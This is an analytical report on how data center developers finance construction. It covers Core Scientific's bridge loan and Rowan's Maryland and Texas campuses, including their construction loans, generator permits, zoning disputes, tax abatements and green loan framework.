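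A developer can also take a loan that is broader than a campus loan but more restricted than a general one. In October 2025, DataBank (2025) increased another credit facility from $725 million to $1.6 billion to pay for current and future construction in several cities, including Dallas and Denver. DataBank can use this facility and the campus loan for its buildings and keep the more flexible revolver for needs that no construction lender will cover.

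### Core Scientific's one-year bridge

Core Scientific is a listed company that mined Bitcoin before it moved into AI data centers. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned $215.4 million from renting out data center space and power (colocation), nearly 60 percent more than in the previous quarter. It was billing customers for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

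Core Scientific's November loan is a bridge loan, short-term debt that a company expects to repay with longer-term money. According to the securities filing, the borrowers are two subsidiaries, Core Scientific Finance II and III (summarized in Basis Desk, *Core Scientific Signs Bridge Credit Facility via Wall Street*, 2026). Morgan Stanley, the collateral agent, holds the security on the lenders' behalf. The parent guarantees the debt (Cape Fear Advisors, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, 2026), so the lenders can pursue it if the subsidiaries don't pay. This makes the loan partly corporate even though the parent is not the borrower.

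The interest rate is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark based on overnight loans, plus a margin of 3.5 percentage points. The margin rises in three steps to 4.75 points. On $925 million, the margin alone would cost about $32 million a year at the start and $44 million at the final step. The increase gives Core Scientific a strong reason to repay early.

Core Scientific may have little choice, because every dollar it raises from new shares, new debt or asset sales must first go toward repaying the bridge loan, as must any fee a tenant pays to end its lease. If the company sold $400 million of shares to start a new campus, the bridge lenders would receive the money instead. The loan therefore lets the company continue its current projects but makes it difficult to begin others until it repays the debt.

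Core Scientific can draw the remaining $200 million only while its market capitalization is at least $3 billion. This condition gives lenders some assurance that the company could still sell shares to repay them. But its share price would probably fall when other funding became scarce, so it could lose access to the $200 million when it needed the money most. Rowan has no public share price, so its lenders would have to use a different test, such as an appraisal of its sites.

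In March, Core Scientific (2026) agreed a similar loan, a $500 million bridge loan with an option to double it, and JPMorgan soon provided the second half. The margin was 2.5 percentage points, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Closes $1 Billion Strategic Financing Facility With Morgan Stanley* (2026). In April, a subsidiary prepared to sell bonds that its parent would not guarantee. Core Scientific (2026) planned to receive a large part of the proceeds from the subsidiary and use some of that money to repay the whole bridge loan.

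This is another way for a developer to recover its early spending. For the earlier hypothetical campus, shareholders had to replace the corporate money. Here the project borrows enough to repay its parent as well as pay its builders. The parent can start another project sooner, but anyone who later lends to the parent has to wait behind a larger project debt.

The company also closed a more conventional corporate loan in August. The $600 million total includes a revolving facility of up to $100 million, according to Core Scientific (2026), and the rest is a letter of credit facility. The agreement limits dividends, further debt and other lenders' claims on the company's assets, and it sets a liquidity requirement. The lenders have a first claim on substantially all the assets of the parent and the subsidiaries that guarantee the loan. Core Scientific (2026) put the fees for a letter of credit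 at 1.75 percent a year plus 0.125 percent for the issuing bank, which is close to the 2 percent assumed for the hypothetical campus.

At the draft Texas rate of $50,000 per megawatt, Core Scientific's $500 million of guarantees would cover 10,000 MW of grid applications, about 20 times the capacity it was billing customers for. The company presumably needs most of the guarantees for bigger obligations, such as paying for substations and power lines. A developer may therefore need far more in letters of credit than its grid applications alone require.

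### The market by late 2026

In June, news reports revealed that the NAIC was looking at insurers' data center investments. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), it told the Financial Times that its valuation office reviews such investments as part of its regular work. The review covers whether ratings properly reflect the tenant's finances, its rights to leave the lease, and the risk of delays and cost overruns, according to AI Brief's *U.S. insurance regulators probe AI data-center credit risk* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. About 20 percent of US life insurers' fixed-income holdings are linked to private and illiquid debt, so doubts about private ratings affect much more than data centers.

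Regulators were still pursuing the wider problem in August. According to *NAIC Report* (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a working group at the NAIC's summer meeting sought more detailed reporting on insurers' investments, particularly private credit, meaning loans made outside the public bond market.

Some evidence supports their concern. In *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what life insurers bought after the 2021 rules tied capital more closely to ratings. The insurers most affected by the change moved toward privately rated bonds. These had inflated ratings compared with other bonds from the same issuer, and they paid more interest than other bonds with the same rating, which suggests that they were riskier. The study isn't specific to data centers and does not show that anyone overrated Aligned's loan, but it gives the NAIC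 a reason to check a loan structured to secure a particular rating.

Bond investors had also become more cautious. Over the previous year developers had relied heavily on junk bonds, which are rated below investment grade. As worries about overspending on AI grew, investors demanded higher yields and new debt became harder to sell, according to 中财网's *Core Scientific 11亿桥贷支持AI扩张* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The $3.3 billion of bonds that Core Scientific sold in April had fallen to about 93.2 cents on the dollar by 1 December, and their yield had risen to nearly 10 percent. Replacing the $925 million bridge with bonds at that yield would cost the company more than $90 million a year in interest.

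Borrowing costs depend heavily on the tenant. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, pays an effective 7 percent on a loan secured on equipment that serves Meta, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It pays between 9 and 15 percent on loans that it guarantees itself, although the 15 percent loan dates from 2023. Fermi, a developer that has only a non-binding letter of intent from a tenant, pays between 12.3 and 16.9 percent on loans for turbines and other power equipment.

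These loans are an imperfect guide to the rate Rowan would pay to borrow for site preparation, because they finance equipment and Fermi is an unusually risky borrower. But their rates suggest that the 8 percent used for the hypothetical campus could be too low for a developer without a tenant. Each month of delay on $300 million of early spending would cost about $2 million at 8 percent, $3.1 million at 12.3 percent and $4.2 million at 16.9 percent.

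Core Scientific responds to doubts about its debt by pointing out that it already has a tenant. All the sites it is developing have 12-year contracts with CoreWeave, and it expects those contracts to bring in about $10 billion. Chief executive Adam Sullivan said that the bridge financing provides important capital in a selective market and that the company expects to complete the bond financing for its planned projects in early 2027, according to 中财网. The rapid growth in colocation revenue supports his case because it shows that Core Scientific can finish buildings and collect rent.

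Having a tenant at every site is a good answer to the fear that developers will build data centers nobody wants to rent, but a weaker one to doubts about whether the tenant can keep paying. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If its other contracts are similarly short, CoreWeave will have to renew them or find new customers several times during a 12-year lease to keep paying its rent. Core Scientific's lenders would then depend on demand for AI computing well into the 2030s.

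## The Bauxite campus in Maryland and its three construction loans

Rowan's first large loans all paid for one campus, Bauxite, which lies a few miles south of the city of Frederick, Maryland, on the site of a former aluminum smelter. Nature Forward's *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD*, a conservation group's critical account, gives the site's history. The smelter opened in 1969, stopped production in 2005 and left cyanide and fluoride in the groundwater. In 2021 the developer Quantum Loophole and the investor TPG Real Estate bought the 2,100-acre site to prepare plots with power and water for data center companies. Catellus, a property developer, took over the lead in 2024. The whole park, known as Quantum Frederick, could eventually draw 2,400 MW, about four times as much as Rowan's part.

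Smelting uses a lot of electricity, so smelter sites are usually close to high-voltage lines. But the contamination slows digging. Rowan needed state approval of an environmental plan even for a temporary power line to the second phase, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Approval* (2025).

### Three phases and at least one known tenant

Quinbrook puts the three phases at about 625 MW in total and the first at 231 MW. The third is 164 MW, according to Societe Generale's *Data Center Alley* (2026), a note by one of that phase's lenders. That leaves about 230 MW for the second, which is consistent with the four buildings of 55 to 66 MW each described in Davis Polk's *Rowan $1.2 billion project financing of four data centers*. Quinbrook also lists more than 1 GW of "planned utility load" at Bauxite without explaining the difference. The larger figure may include later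 phases, or power for cooling that the 625 MW total leaves out.

Rowan delivered the first phase in late 2025. The second broke ground in February 2025 and was due in 2026. It was probably still unfinished in May 2026, when Rowan's home page listed only 230 MW as operational. The third broke ground in August 2025, and Societe Generale expects it to reach stabilization, the point at which a building is complete and earning steady rent, later in 2027.

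Rowan did not name any tenants in its loan announcements, but state records place Amazon at the first phase. A letter to Rowan from the Maryland Department of the Environment, *Emissions Unit Construction Activity Prior to Issuance of Air Permit* (2025), gives the address of Bauxite I and mentions Amazon's application to install generators there. Amazon applied in February 2026 to install generators at four more buildings, according to the department's *Notice of Air Quality Permit to Construct Application and Public Informational Meeting* (2026). The second phase also has four buildings, and Societe Generale wrote that "a leading global technology company" leases the first two phases, so Amazon is probably the tenant of both. Societe Generale describes the third phase's tenant only as an investment-grade hyperscaler with a long lease.

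### The overflow from Northern Virginia

Bauxite is about 25 miles north of Data Center Alley in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center cluster. Cloud companies want to build near their existing data centers because they keep synchronized copies of customers' data in several buildings, so that one can take over if another fails. A signal would cross the 40-mile fiber link planned between Quantum Frederick and Northern Virginia in about a third of a millisecond, a delay that most cloud services can easily tolerate. Amazon named its first four Frederick buildings after Baltimore's airport (BWI) and the next four after Dulles in Northern Virginia (IAD), which may mean it plans to run the later ones as part of its Virginia cluster.

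Societe Generale attributes the spread of data centers into Maryland to shortages of land and power in Virginia, and Quinbrook calls Bauxite a "pressure relief valve" for the Virginia market. Both have money in the campus, but the explanation is plausible. Frederick and Northern Virginia have different local utilities but share a regional grid, so a hyperscaler that builds in Frederick avoids Virginia's crowded local lines but would still be affected by a regional shortage of power plants.

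### Loans of $3.14 billion

Rowan announced the three loans within eight months, the first in a release (Rowan Digital Infrastructure, 2025). The third is also labeled a green loan.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 16 January 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 11 September 2025 |
| Amount | $975 million | $1.24 billion | $925 million |
| Project company | Rowan Frederick LLC | Rowan Frederick II LLC | Rowan Frederick III LLC |
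| Lead banks | MUFG, SMBC, Mizuho, Scotiabank | SMBC, MUFG, Mizuho, TD Securities | SMBC, MUFG, Mizuho, Societe Generale |
| Lenders at closing | 13 | 14 | Not announced |
| Buildings | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Capacity | 231 MW | About 230 MW | 164 MW |
| Loan per MW | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $5.6 million |

Davis Polk names the borrower only for the third loan. The other two companies presumably borrowed for their own phases. All three companies were parties to *In the Matter of Frederick County Data Center Referendum Committee* (2026), a Supreme Court of Maryland case over local zoning.

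The three loans total about $5 million per megawatt, roughly half the figure for Temple, where Rowan is building turnkey data centers, and almost three times the figure for Cinco. Amazon therefore probably supplies part of the equipment at Bauxite, as its application for the generator permit also suggests.

The loans don't include the owners' equity. If the owners supplied a quarter of the money, the total would be about $4.2 billion, or $6.7 million per megawatt. Neither figure includes equipment that the tenant buys, and the computers alone can cost more than the building. The capacity is also uncertain. Nature Forward gives 300 MW for the first phase, which would lower that phase's loan to about $3.3 million per megawatt.

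Rowan does not explain why the second loan is 27 percent larger than the first for almost the same capacity. The two phases are too close in floor area to account for the difference. Data Center Map's *Rowan Bauxite II Campus* lists 822,620 square feet for the second phase, and Rowan planned 800,000 for the first. The tenant may be buying less of the equipment in the second phase, or the owners may have put in a smaller share of the money.

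### Selling the second loan to other banks

Few banks want to hold a loan of $1.24 billion alone, so the lead banks syndicate it by negotiating the terms, committing the money and selling parts of the loan to others. When Rowan announced the second loan, 14 lenders had joined, with an average share of $89 million, and Rowan expected more banks to join in March. Six more would have reduced the average to $62 million.

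The loan had already closed, so Rowan did not have to wait for the March round, and the banks took the risk that the loan would sell badly. Suppose that each of the four lead banks had committed $310 million and wanted to keep $100 million. If other banks buy the remaining $840 million, the lead banks collect fees for arranging the whole loan but keep less than a third of the risk. If nobody buys, each lead bank holds three times what it wanted and may be able to lend little to Rowan's next project. Loan agreements often let the lead banks raise the interest rate when a loan sells poorly, which passes some of this risk back to the borrower.

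Rowan counted four new lenders in the second loan, which implies that ten of the original 13 had returned by closing and three had not. Those three may have doubted the project, or they may have reached their limit for lending to a single campus.

### What lenders learn from an earlier phase

Lenders to a later phase can check whether the developer kept to its schedule and budget on an earlier one, and whether the utility supplied power on time. Bauxite's second loan came too early for most of these checks. Rowan announced it 40 days after the first loan, and the first building did not reach its full height until April. Banks could still save time by reusing their research on the site and the tenant. By the third loan, in September, the first phase was substantially complete.

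Repeat lending also puts more of a bank's money in one place. A bank that took $60 million of each of the three loans would have $180 million in one park. Separate project companies do not protect the bank from a problem that all the phases share, such as a fault in the local grid. If Amazon rents the first two phases and leaves both when its leases end, about 460 MW will need new tenants in the same area at roughly the same time. The buyers or new lenders whose money repays the construction loans will consider that possibility.

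### Backup generators

The developer Aligned had already withdrawn from the park after the state's utility regulator refused to exempt its 168 diesel generators from the approval process for power stations. Aligned returned after a 2024 state law exempted backup generators.

On 31 December 2025, after Rowan had delivered the first phase, the Maryland Department of the Environment told it to stop all generator construction at the site immediately. Inspectors had seen concrete foundations, electrical conduit and transformers for generators that did not yet have an air permit. The department issued the permit 12 weeks later, according to its *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026).

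Nature Forward wrote that no data center in the park was operating in June 2026, a month after Rowan's home page listed 230 MW as operational. Both statements can be true if Rowan counts a building as operational once the tenant takes it over. Rent normally starts then, but a tenant that cannot install backup power may dispute whether the building is ready.

The permit covers 99 generators with a combined output of 258 MW. They may run only in emergencies and for testing and maintenance. The site on Digital Drive is less than a mile from an elementary school, according to FOX 5 DC's *Frederick County residents voice concerns over Amazon's plan to install diesel generators*. About 100 people attended a hearing at the school in December 2025. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application Submitted by Amazon Data Services, Inc*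 (2026) sets out their objections and the department's answers.

One resident pointed out that the equipment for removing nitrogen oxides, a harmful part of diesel exhaust, works only when hot, so a short test could end before the equipment starts working. The department agreed that cold engines run without this control and had allowed for it. Amazon may burn up to 130,672 gallons of diesel a year without the control and 421,483 gallons with it. These limits should keep emissions below 25 tons, the level at which the campus would count as a major source of pollution and face stricter rules.

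Another feared that an outage of several days would use up the annual limit. The department cited six comparable Amazon campuses in Virginia, which emitted between 2 and 22 tons a year from 2022 to 2024, mostly without such controls. These figures are good evidence for ordinary years but weak evidence for a year with a long outage, because Virginia operators reported at most two outages a year, lasting one to five hours. The second group of Amazon buildings would have the same main generators, so if it gets its own 25-ton limit, the two campuses together could emit almost 50 tons a year.

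### The fight over land

In 2025 the county decided to confine data centers to the area around the old smelter. It wanted to prevent sprawl and keep other industrial land for businesses such as life sciences, according to the Maryland Department of Planning (2025). That June, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater paused new applications while the council wrote the rules, out of concern that developers would rush to apply first (Frederick County, 2025). The hold exempted projects that already had a public facilities agreement with the county, according to WFMD's *Temporary Hold Placed On Data Centers In Frederick County*.

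The Frederick County Council voted 5 to 2 in December 2025 for a data center zone of about 2,600 acres, according to WTOP's *Frederick County Council approves proposal that could lead to more data centers*. Data centers could previously use 5,000 acres of industrial land, so the zone cut the available area by almost half, but it was 1,000 acres larger than the planning commission had recommended, according to Nachman (2026), in *Counties scramble to respond to data centers, setting moratoriums, a ban*. The council rezoned 838 acres of farmland for the zone, according to Key (2026), in *Frederick County Approves Petition for Data Center Referendum*. The League of Women Voters of Frederick County objected in its *LWVFC Statement on Frederick County Data Center Development* (2026) that the county's own master plan had marked about 800 acres of the zone for preservation.

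Opponents then tried to put the zoning ordinance to a public vote in November 2026. They needed 15,611 valid signatures and collected 21,029, according to the Circuit Court for Frederick County's *Petition of Quantum Maryland, LLC, et al* (2026). Rowan's three project companies were among the developers, landowners and voters who sued to prevent the vote. A 2025 county law allows data centers only inside the zone, and the ordinance set the zone's boundaries. Repeal might therefore have eliminated all the land in the county where a new data center was legal, not only the extra farmland.

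The circuit court ruled against the referendum in June, partly because the drafters of the county's charter had meant to keep zoning out of public votes. The Supreme Court of Maryland upheld the judgment on 30 June.

The next day Fitzwater paused new applications for data centers and their substations until the end of the year. Gibson (2026) reported in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* that a second order requires developers to register their expected power use with the state's utility regulator before the county reviews a project. Fitzwater told Nachman that the county cannot withdraw approvals it has already given, so projects under construction can continue.

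Catellus offered the county $110 million for schools, parks and other local needs. In return, the county would have kept its development rules for the project unchanged for at least eight years and possibly 13, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). Fitzwater rejected the offer in September after hearing from residents and extended the pause to 1 July 2027, according to Gibson's *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (2026).

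Rowan's case to the county rests on taxes and jobs. Rowan Digital Infrastructure's *Technology Takes Center Stage in Frederick County* (2024) cited a forecast of $41 million a year in local taxes from the whole park. Maryland Tech Council's *New Analysis Shows Rowan's Data Centers Will Provide Major Boost* puts Rowan's own three phases at $19 million a year in county taxes and 275 direct jobs. The council is an industry group and commissioned both studies, but the tax claim has some independent support. By July 2026 the park had generated more than $50 million in recordation tax, a one-time charge on deeds and mortgages, and Rowan's construction loans may account for a large part of it. The jobs case is weaker, since 275 jobs are few for a campus with more than $3 billion of debt.

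The pause mainly affects what Rowan can build next. If Quinbrook's 1 GW includes further phases, at least 375 MW may have to wait until July 2027 or later. The restrictions may even help lenders to the existing phases, because they make competing data centers harder to build. By August 2026, 13 Maryland counties had paused data center development and Harford County had banned it. In October, Frederick still had the state's only large-scale data center development, according to *How data centers came to dominate politics in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026).

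## The Cinco and Temple campuses in Texas

With new applications in Frederick County on hold, much of Rowan's near-term growth depends on Texas, where it took out two construction loans in 2026. Cinco is in Medina County, just west of San Antonio, and Temple is in Bell County, north of Austin. The first phase of each campus is 300 MW, but Rowan borrowed more than five times as much for Temple as for Cinco.

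| | Cinco | Temple |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 440 acres | About 700 acres |
| Loan announced | 11 February 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Amount | $551 million | $2.9 billion |
| Lead banks | TD and Mizuho | SMBC |
| Debt per MW | $1.8 million | $9.7 million |
| Type of building | Not announced, probably a powered shell | Turnkey |
| Minimum investment | $900 million | $700 million |
| Expected delivery | Late 2026 or 2027 | Late 2027 |
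| Permanent jobs | Nearly 200, including indirect jobs | 40 |

### The two loans

Cinco's $551 million financing consists of a $536 million term loan and up to $15 million in letters of credit. Huntington National Bank and the Chinese bank ICBC arranged it with TD and Mizuho, according to Rowan. The debt comes to about $1.8 million per megawatt, with or without the letters of credit.

White & Case puts the Temple loan at $2.9 billion. Rowan rounds this to "nearly $3 billion" in the text of its release and "$3B" in the headline, and its law firm, Milbank (2026), rounds it to "approximately $3 billion". White & Case refers to "credit facilities" in the plural, so the $2.9 billion may also include some letters of credit. In that case Temple's cash debt would be slightly below $9.7 million per megawatt. SMBC was the left lead arranger, the bank that is listed first among the arrangers and usually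 runs the sale of the loan to other lenders.

### What a turnkey building adds

Rowan describes Temple as turnkey, so its loan has to pay for equipment that the tenant of a powered shell would normally buy:

- transformers and switchgear inside the campus, which lower the voltage and distribute the power
- batteries that keep the computers running until the backup generators start, and the generators themselves
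- chillers, pumps and pipes for cooling
- control systems, and tests of all this equipment under load before the tenant moves in

DataBank's $2 billion loan for 180 MW at Red Oak works out to $11.1 million per megawatt, a rough guide to the usual price. The three buildings there have about 600,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Dallas firm snaps up $2B construction loan for Red Oak data center* (2026). DataBank runs its own data centers, so it presumably buys the electrical and cooling equipment. Temple's first project includes a building of one million square feet, according to Connect CRE's *Rowan Closes on 3rd Temple Data Center Deal*, which gives it the same floor area per megawatt as Red Oak. Temple's loan therefore looks normal for a turnkey data center in Texas, while Cinco's looks unusual.

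Rowan has not announced whether Cinco is turnkey or a powered shell. Milbank's note covers both loans but uses "turnkey" only for Temple, which is weak evidence that Cinco is a powered shell. In January 2026, a Rowan employee described Cinco's chillers and the sound barriers around its generators, according to Perkins's *Go Medina crowd hears data center presentation*. That doesn't show that Cinco is turnkey, because the finished data center will need both, whoever pays for them.

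The best evidence is the difference in cost per megawatt, which a larger contribution from Cinco's owners could not explain. Even if the owners paid half the cost of Cinco and a quarter of the cost of Temple, Cinco would cost $3.7 million per megawatt, compared with $12.9 million at Temple.

The loan probably covers all 300 MW at Cinco. Davis Polk, which advised the lenders, describes it as paying for a 300 MW data center. Rowan wrote that the loan supports "the first of many development phases", but Quinbrook uses the name "Cinco 1" for the 300 MW and plans 1 GW on the whole site, so the "many" phases are probably the other 700 MW. The local utility is supplying the power in steps, which Perkins reports as 60 MW by mid-2026, 150 MW in September 2026 and 300 MW in 2028. If the loan paid for only the first 60 MW, it would come to $9.2 million per megawatt, almost the same as Temple. Spread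 over 300 MW, it comes to a fifth of that, so Cinco is most likely a powered shell, or close to one.

The two loans differ by about $2.35 billion. At the 7 percent return in AWS's sale to the Blackstone trust, that difference would add about $165 million a year to the turnkey campus's rent. Rowan would probably ask for more than that, because batteries and chillers wear out sooner than walls. The tenant avoids a large upfront purchase and spreads the cost over its lease.

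Who pays for the equipment also affects the lenders' risk. A tenant that installs its own equipment at Cinco would lose much of what it spent if it left early, so it has a strong reason to stay. At Temple, Rowan and its lenders have paid for the equipment, and if the tenant left, they would have to find another that wants it.

Quinbrook expects 1.6 GW of power at Temple by 2030, 1.3 GW more than this first phase. Turnkey buildings for the rest would require about $12.6 billion of debt at the current debt per megawatt, compared with $2.4 billion for powered shells at Cinco's debt per megawatt. Rowan would also have to commit far more corporate money to equipment orders before each construction loan closed.

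### Construction schedules

Rowan expected Cinco to be operational 18 to 24 months after groundbreaking, according to GovTech. Rowan dates the groundbreaking to September 2025, which would put the opening between March and September 2027. Quinbrook gives an earlier date, late 2026. The building could be ready then, but on the schedule Perkins reports, the tenant would have only half of its power until 2028. If the rent rises with the available power, as it does in some data center leases, the lenders won't see the full rent until 2028.

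Temple's schedule has slipped by about a year. In September 2025, Temple EDC (2025), the nonprofit that recruits businesses for the city, expected completion in fall 2026. By January 2026, Rowan (2026) expected operations in 2027, and Quinbrook now gives late 2027. Construction began in late 2025 (Rowan, *Temple*), so finishing in late 2027 would mean about two years of construction. When the loan closed, Rowan expected construction to take 12 to 18 months (Williams, *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Receives $3B in Construction Financing for Data Center Campus*). At an illustrative rate of 7 percent, interest on the full $2.9 billion is about $17 million a month, or about $100 million for a six-month delay.

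The project may have grown after the city approved it. Before construction began, Boyd's *Temple Okays Just Under $16M in Incentives for Data Center Builder* put the potential cost of the campus at $1.2 billion, or $4 million per megawatt. The loan alone is now more than twice that. Rowan has not confirmed it, but if the tenant chose a turnkey building only after the approval, that would explain both the higher cost and the later date, since the equipment takes a long time to buy, install and test.

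### Sites of 300 and 700 acres

The 300- and 700-acre sites mentioned in local coverage of Rowan's plans in Temple are separate campuses. Project Temple, which the $2.9 billion loan finances, covers 707 acres, according to Connect CRE. Project Ranger covers more than 300 acres, according to KXXV's *Project Ranger*, a local television report.

A third site of about 300 acres lies next to Project Temple. Rowan had planned three buildings for Project Temple, but the city wanted the third building's location for a landfill expansion. Giving up that location delayed the building by nearly a year, and Rowan moved it to the neighboring land, according to KXXV's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure pursues final planned data center in Temple*. Rowan calls it the Lasso Building and expects to start construction in early 2027.

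### What a minimum investment measures

Rowan promotes Temple as a "minimum $700 million investment", which is less than a quarter of what it has borrowed to build the campus. The figure comes from a tax agreement. A Texas city can designate a reinvestment zone and waive part of the tax on property a company adds there. In return, the company promises to add property worth at least a set amount and usually to create jobs.

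The minimum investment is the amount Rowan has promised to spend. Rowan has good reason to keep it low, because it could lose the tax break if it spends less but faces no penalty if it spends more. The minimum therefore gives little indication of what the campus will cost.

Perkins describes Cinco's $900 million as an investment over 20 years, so it may include later replacements and upgrades. This means the $900 million is not a reliable guide to the cost of construction, nor is the $349 million by which it exceeds Cinco's loan a reliable guide to the owners' share of that cost.

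Rowan also now counts its minimum investment at Temple differently. Boyd reported $700 million for the whole project, but by August 2026 KXXV was reporting $700 million for each building. That comes to $1.4 billion for the two buildings under construction at Project Temple and $4.2 billion for all six that Rowan plans in the city. In April, *Temple City Council Approves Third Data Center Amid Record Protest*, a report by the local radio station US 105, had given a minimum of $2.1 billion and 120 jobs, apparently for three campuses. By August the investment figure had doubled, but the jobs figure was still "at least 120".

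### Temple's tax break

The city will waive half of its tax for ten years on the increase in the value of buildings and equipment at Project Temple. Boyd values this abatement at about $15.8 million. Rowan must create 40 full-time jobs with an average salary of $80,000, so the city gives up about $395,000 in tax for each job. Temple EDC expected 30 of those jobs in the first phase and another ten by the end of 2029. Construction employs about 600 people by Rowan's estimate, but only until the campus is complete.

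The abatement may be worth much more than Boyd's figure. In an open letter from the City of Temple, Mayor Tim Davis wrote that each Rowan project should bring the city about $7 million a year during the abatement and $12 million afterward. If the end of the abatement accounts for the whole increase, the city is giving up about $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years, which is $1.25 million per job. The $15.8 million estimate may assume that Rowan builds little more than the minimum, while Davis's figures would fit a project about three times as large.

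Rowan's own forecasts seem more cautious. Its August estimate was $45 million a year in direct tax revenue from all six buildings, shared among schools and other public services. If the city alone eventually received $12 million from each of three campuses, only $9 million would remain for the schools, the county and other services. That is implausible, because school taxes are usually the largest part of a Texas property tax bill. Either Davis's forecast is too high or Rowan's is based on the minimum investment. The size of the Temple loan makes the second explanation more likely, but the tax will depend on how appraisers value the equipment as it ages.

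The best argument for the abatement is that the land was outside the city, in Temple's extraterritorial jurisdiction, a surrounding area where the city has limited powers and cannot charge property tax. Rowan agreed to let the city annex it. Collecting half the usual tax is a good deal for the city if Rowan would otherwise have built outside the city limits and paid none, but a worse one if Rowan needed city water and other services badly enough to accept annexation without the abatement.

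### Objections in Temple

The April council meeting on Project Ranger lasted more than seven hours and drew nearly 150 protesters, according to US 105. The council approved the project 4-0, with one abstention. Opponents then announced a petition to recall Davis and two council members. The recall failed, and their group, Temple Stands Together, is now trying to change the city's recall rules.

In September the group's founder, Sarah Royer, objected that the city had given Rowan a 50 percent tax abatement and Meta a 75 percent one while residents had to repay $118 million in debt for the companies' infrastructure. Davis replied that people who complain about high taxes and city debt were rejecting a chance to strengthen the tax base, according to KXXV's *Temple council talks data center tax breaks and regulations*.

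If the city repaid $118 million over 20 years at 4 percent, it would pay about $8.7 million a year. Three Rowan campuses at Davis's figure of $7 million each would bring in $21 million, well over twice that amount. In April, however, Rowan promised only "at least $8.4 million" in property taxes during the abatement. If that is an annual figure for the city, it would not quite cover the debt payments, though Meta would also contribute. Royer's complaint is reasonable if Rowan builds only the minimum, but the size of the Temple loan suggests that it is building much more. The city may also have to start repaying its debt before the data centers are complete and paying substantial tax.

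Williams (2026) reported in *Temple council approves Rowan data center tax break, $38M investment deal* that the council approved a tax break for the Lasso Building that month, together with a $38.5 million infrastructure deal. That amount is about a third of the debt Royer cited, but it eases the burden only if it pays for work the city would otherwise have borrowed to do.

Residents also worry about noise. The city was considering a 200-foot buffer between data centers and homes, which one neighbor called too little because it is shorter than a football field. Davis responds that annexation gives the city control. Rowan must have acoustical engineers prepare a noise plan, get it approved before construction and pass tests before operations begin. These tests protect residents better than distance alone, because the noise that reaches a house also depends on the equipment and the barriers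 around it. But they help only if the city is willing to delay the data center's opening when it fails them, even though it would be a very large taxpayer.

Davis argued that Temple would share the effects on the Texas grid even if Rowan built in another city. He is largely right about regional power supplies and transmission costs, but his argument doesn't apply to noise, traffic or land use, which mostly affect people nearby.

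### Promised benefits at Cinco

Rowan forecasts that Cinco will bring local taxing bodies $175.8 million in net benefits over 20 years, or about $8.8 million a year. The Lytle school district would get the most, $49.3 million, followed by the city of Lytle with $40.4 million and Medina County with $35.4 million. Net benefits are usually what remains after tax breaks and the cost of public services, but Perkins does not report the terms of any abatement. According to GovTech, the site is in an unincorporated part of the county. Lytle would therefore normally have to annex it before charging property tax, as Temple annexed Rowan's land there.

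Rowan promises nearly 200 permanent jobs at Cinco, but that number is not comparable to the 40 at Temple because it includes indirect jobs, such as those at suppliers and local shops. A campus of the same size probably needs a similar number of people on site.

Perkins describes water as a main local concern, and Rowan replied that its cooling system would reuse the same water for years. Rowan also voluntarily agreed to let a third party monitor traffic, noise and dust during construction. In Temple, by contrast, the city can enforce its noise and traffic rules through zoning.

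### Tax breaks as a county's only leverage

Texas counties have much less power over construction than cities do. In June 2026 Bell County's commissioners considered ending tax abatements for data centers, after residents asked them to stop offering incentives and pause construction. They postponed the decision. The abatement policy is the county's only legal authority over data centers, according to KXXV's *Bell County commissioners table data center tax abatement changes*. The county can therefore impose conditions only on companies that seek a tax break.

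County Judge David Blackburn, who heads the commissioners court, warned that without abatements the county would become "the wild, wild west" for data centers, as Texas Scorecard's *Bell County Postpones Removing Data Centers From Tax Abatements* reports. His argument is legally sound, but it means the county must give up tax revenue to regulate a project. Developers will also accept the county's conditions only if the tax break is worth more to them than the conditions cost. The commissioners asked the state legislature for the power to impose some requirements directly, including that data center companies pay for their own electric infrastructure.

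## Rowan's sustainability claims and its green loans

Rowan has made environmental promises to its lenders as well as to the towns where it builds. It calls itself a developer of sustainable data centers, and by May 2026 it had raised $4.4 billion under its Green Finance Framework, its own rules for which projects it can fund with debt labeled green. The label applies to what Rowan spends the money on, but most of a data center's emissions come later, from the electricity it uses, which the tenant usually has more control over than Rowan does.

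### How a green loan works

A green loan is one that the borrower promises to spend on projects that meet environmental criteria. The Green Loan Principles, a voluntary standard from the lending industry's trade associations, have four core components: the borrower lists the uses that qualify, explains how it will choose projects, tracks the money so that none of it pays for something else, and reports to the lenders, usually every year, on where the money went and the expected environmental benefit. Many borrowers also pay an outside firm to review these arrangements.

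Green loans can cover a broad list of uses. Sustainalytics' *eStruxture Green Finance Framework* (2025), which covers another data center company, lists energy efficiency, renewable energy, water management and "eco-efficient" products as eligible. Efficiency and renewable energy are separate categories, so under similar rules a data center might qualify by using electricity efficiently, even if the electricity comes from a gas plant.

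Rowan's announcements of its green loans name the framework and its rating but don't give the thresholds a campus must meet. Green finance rules for data centers often set a maximum power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other equipment use half as much electricity as the computers. Many new hyperscale data centers achieve about 1.2, so a limit of 1.5 would exclude few of them.

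Rowan's project loans are easy to track because a company that owns only the Temple campus can spend its loan only there. A corporate-level loan needs closer tracking because Rowan could use it for a qualifying campus, a speculative site or salaries.

### What the "Strong" rating assesses

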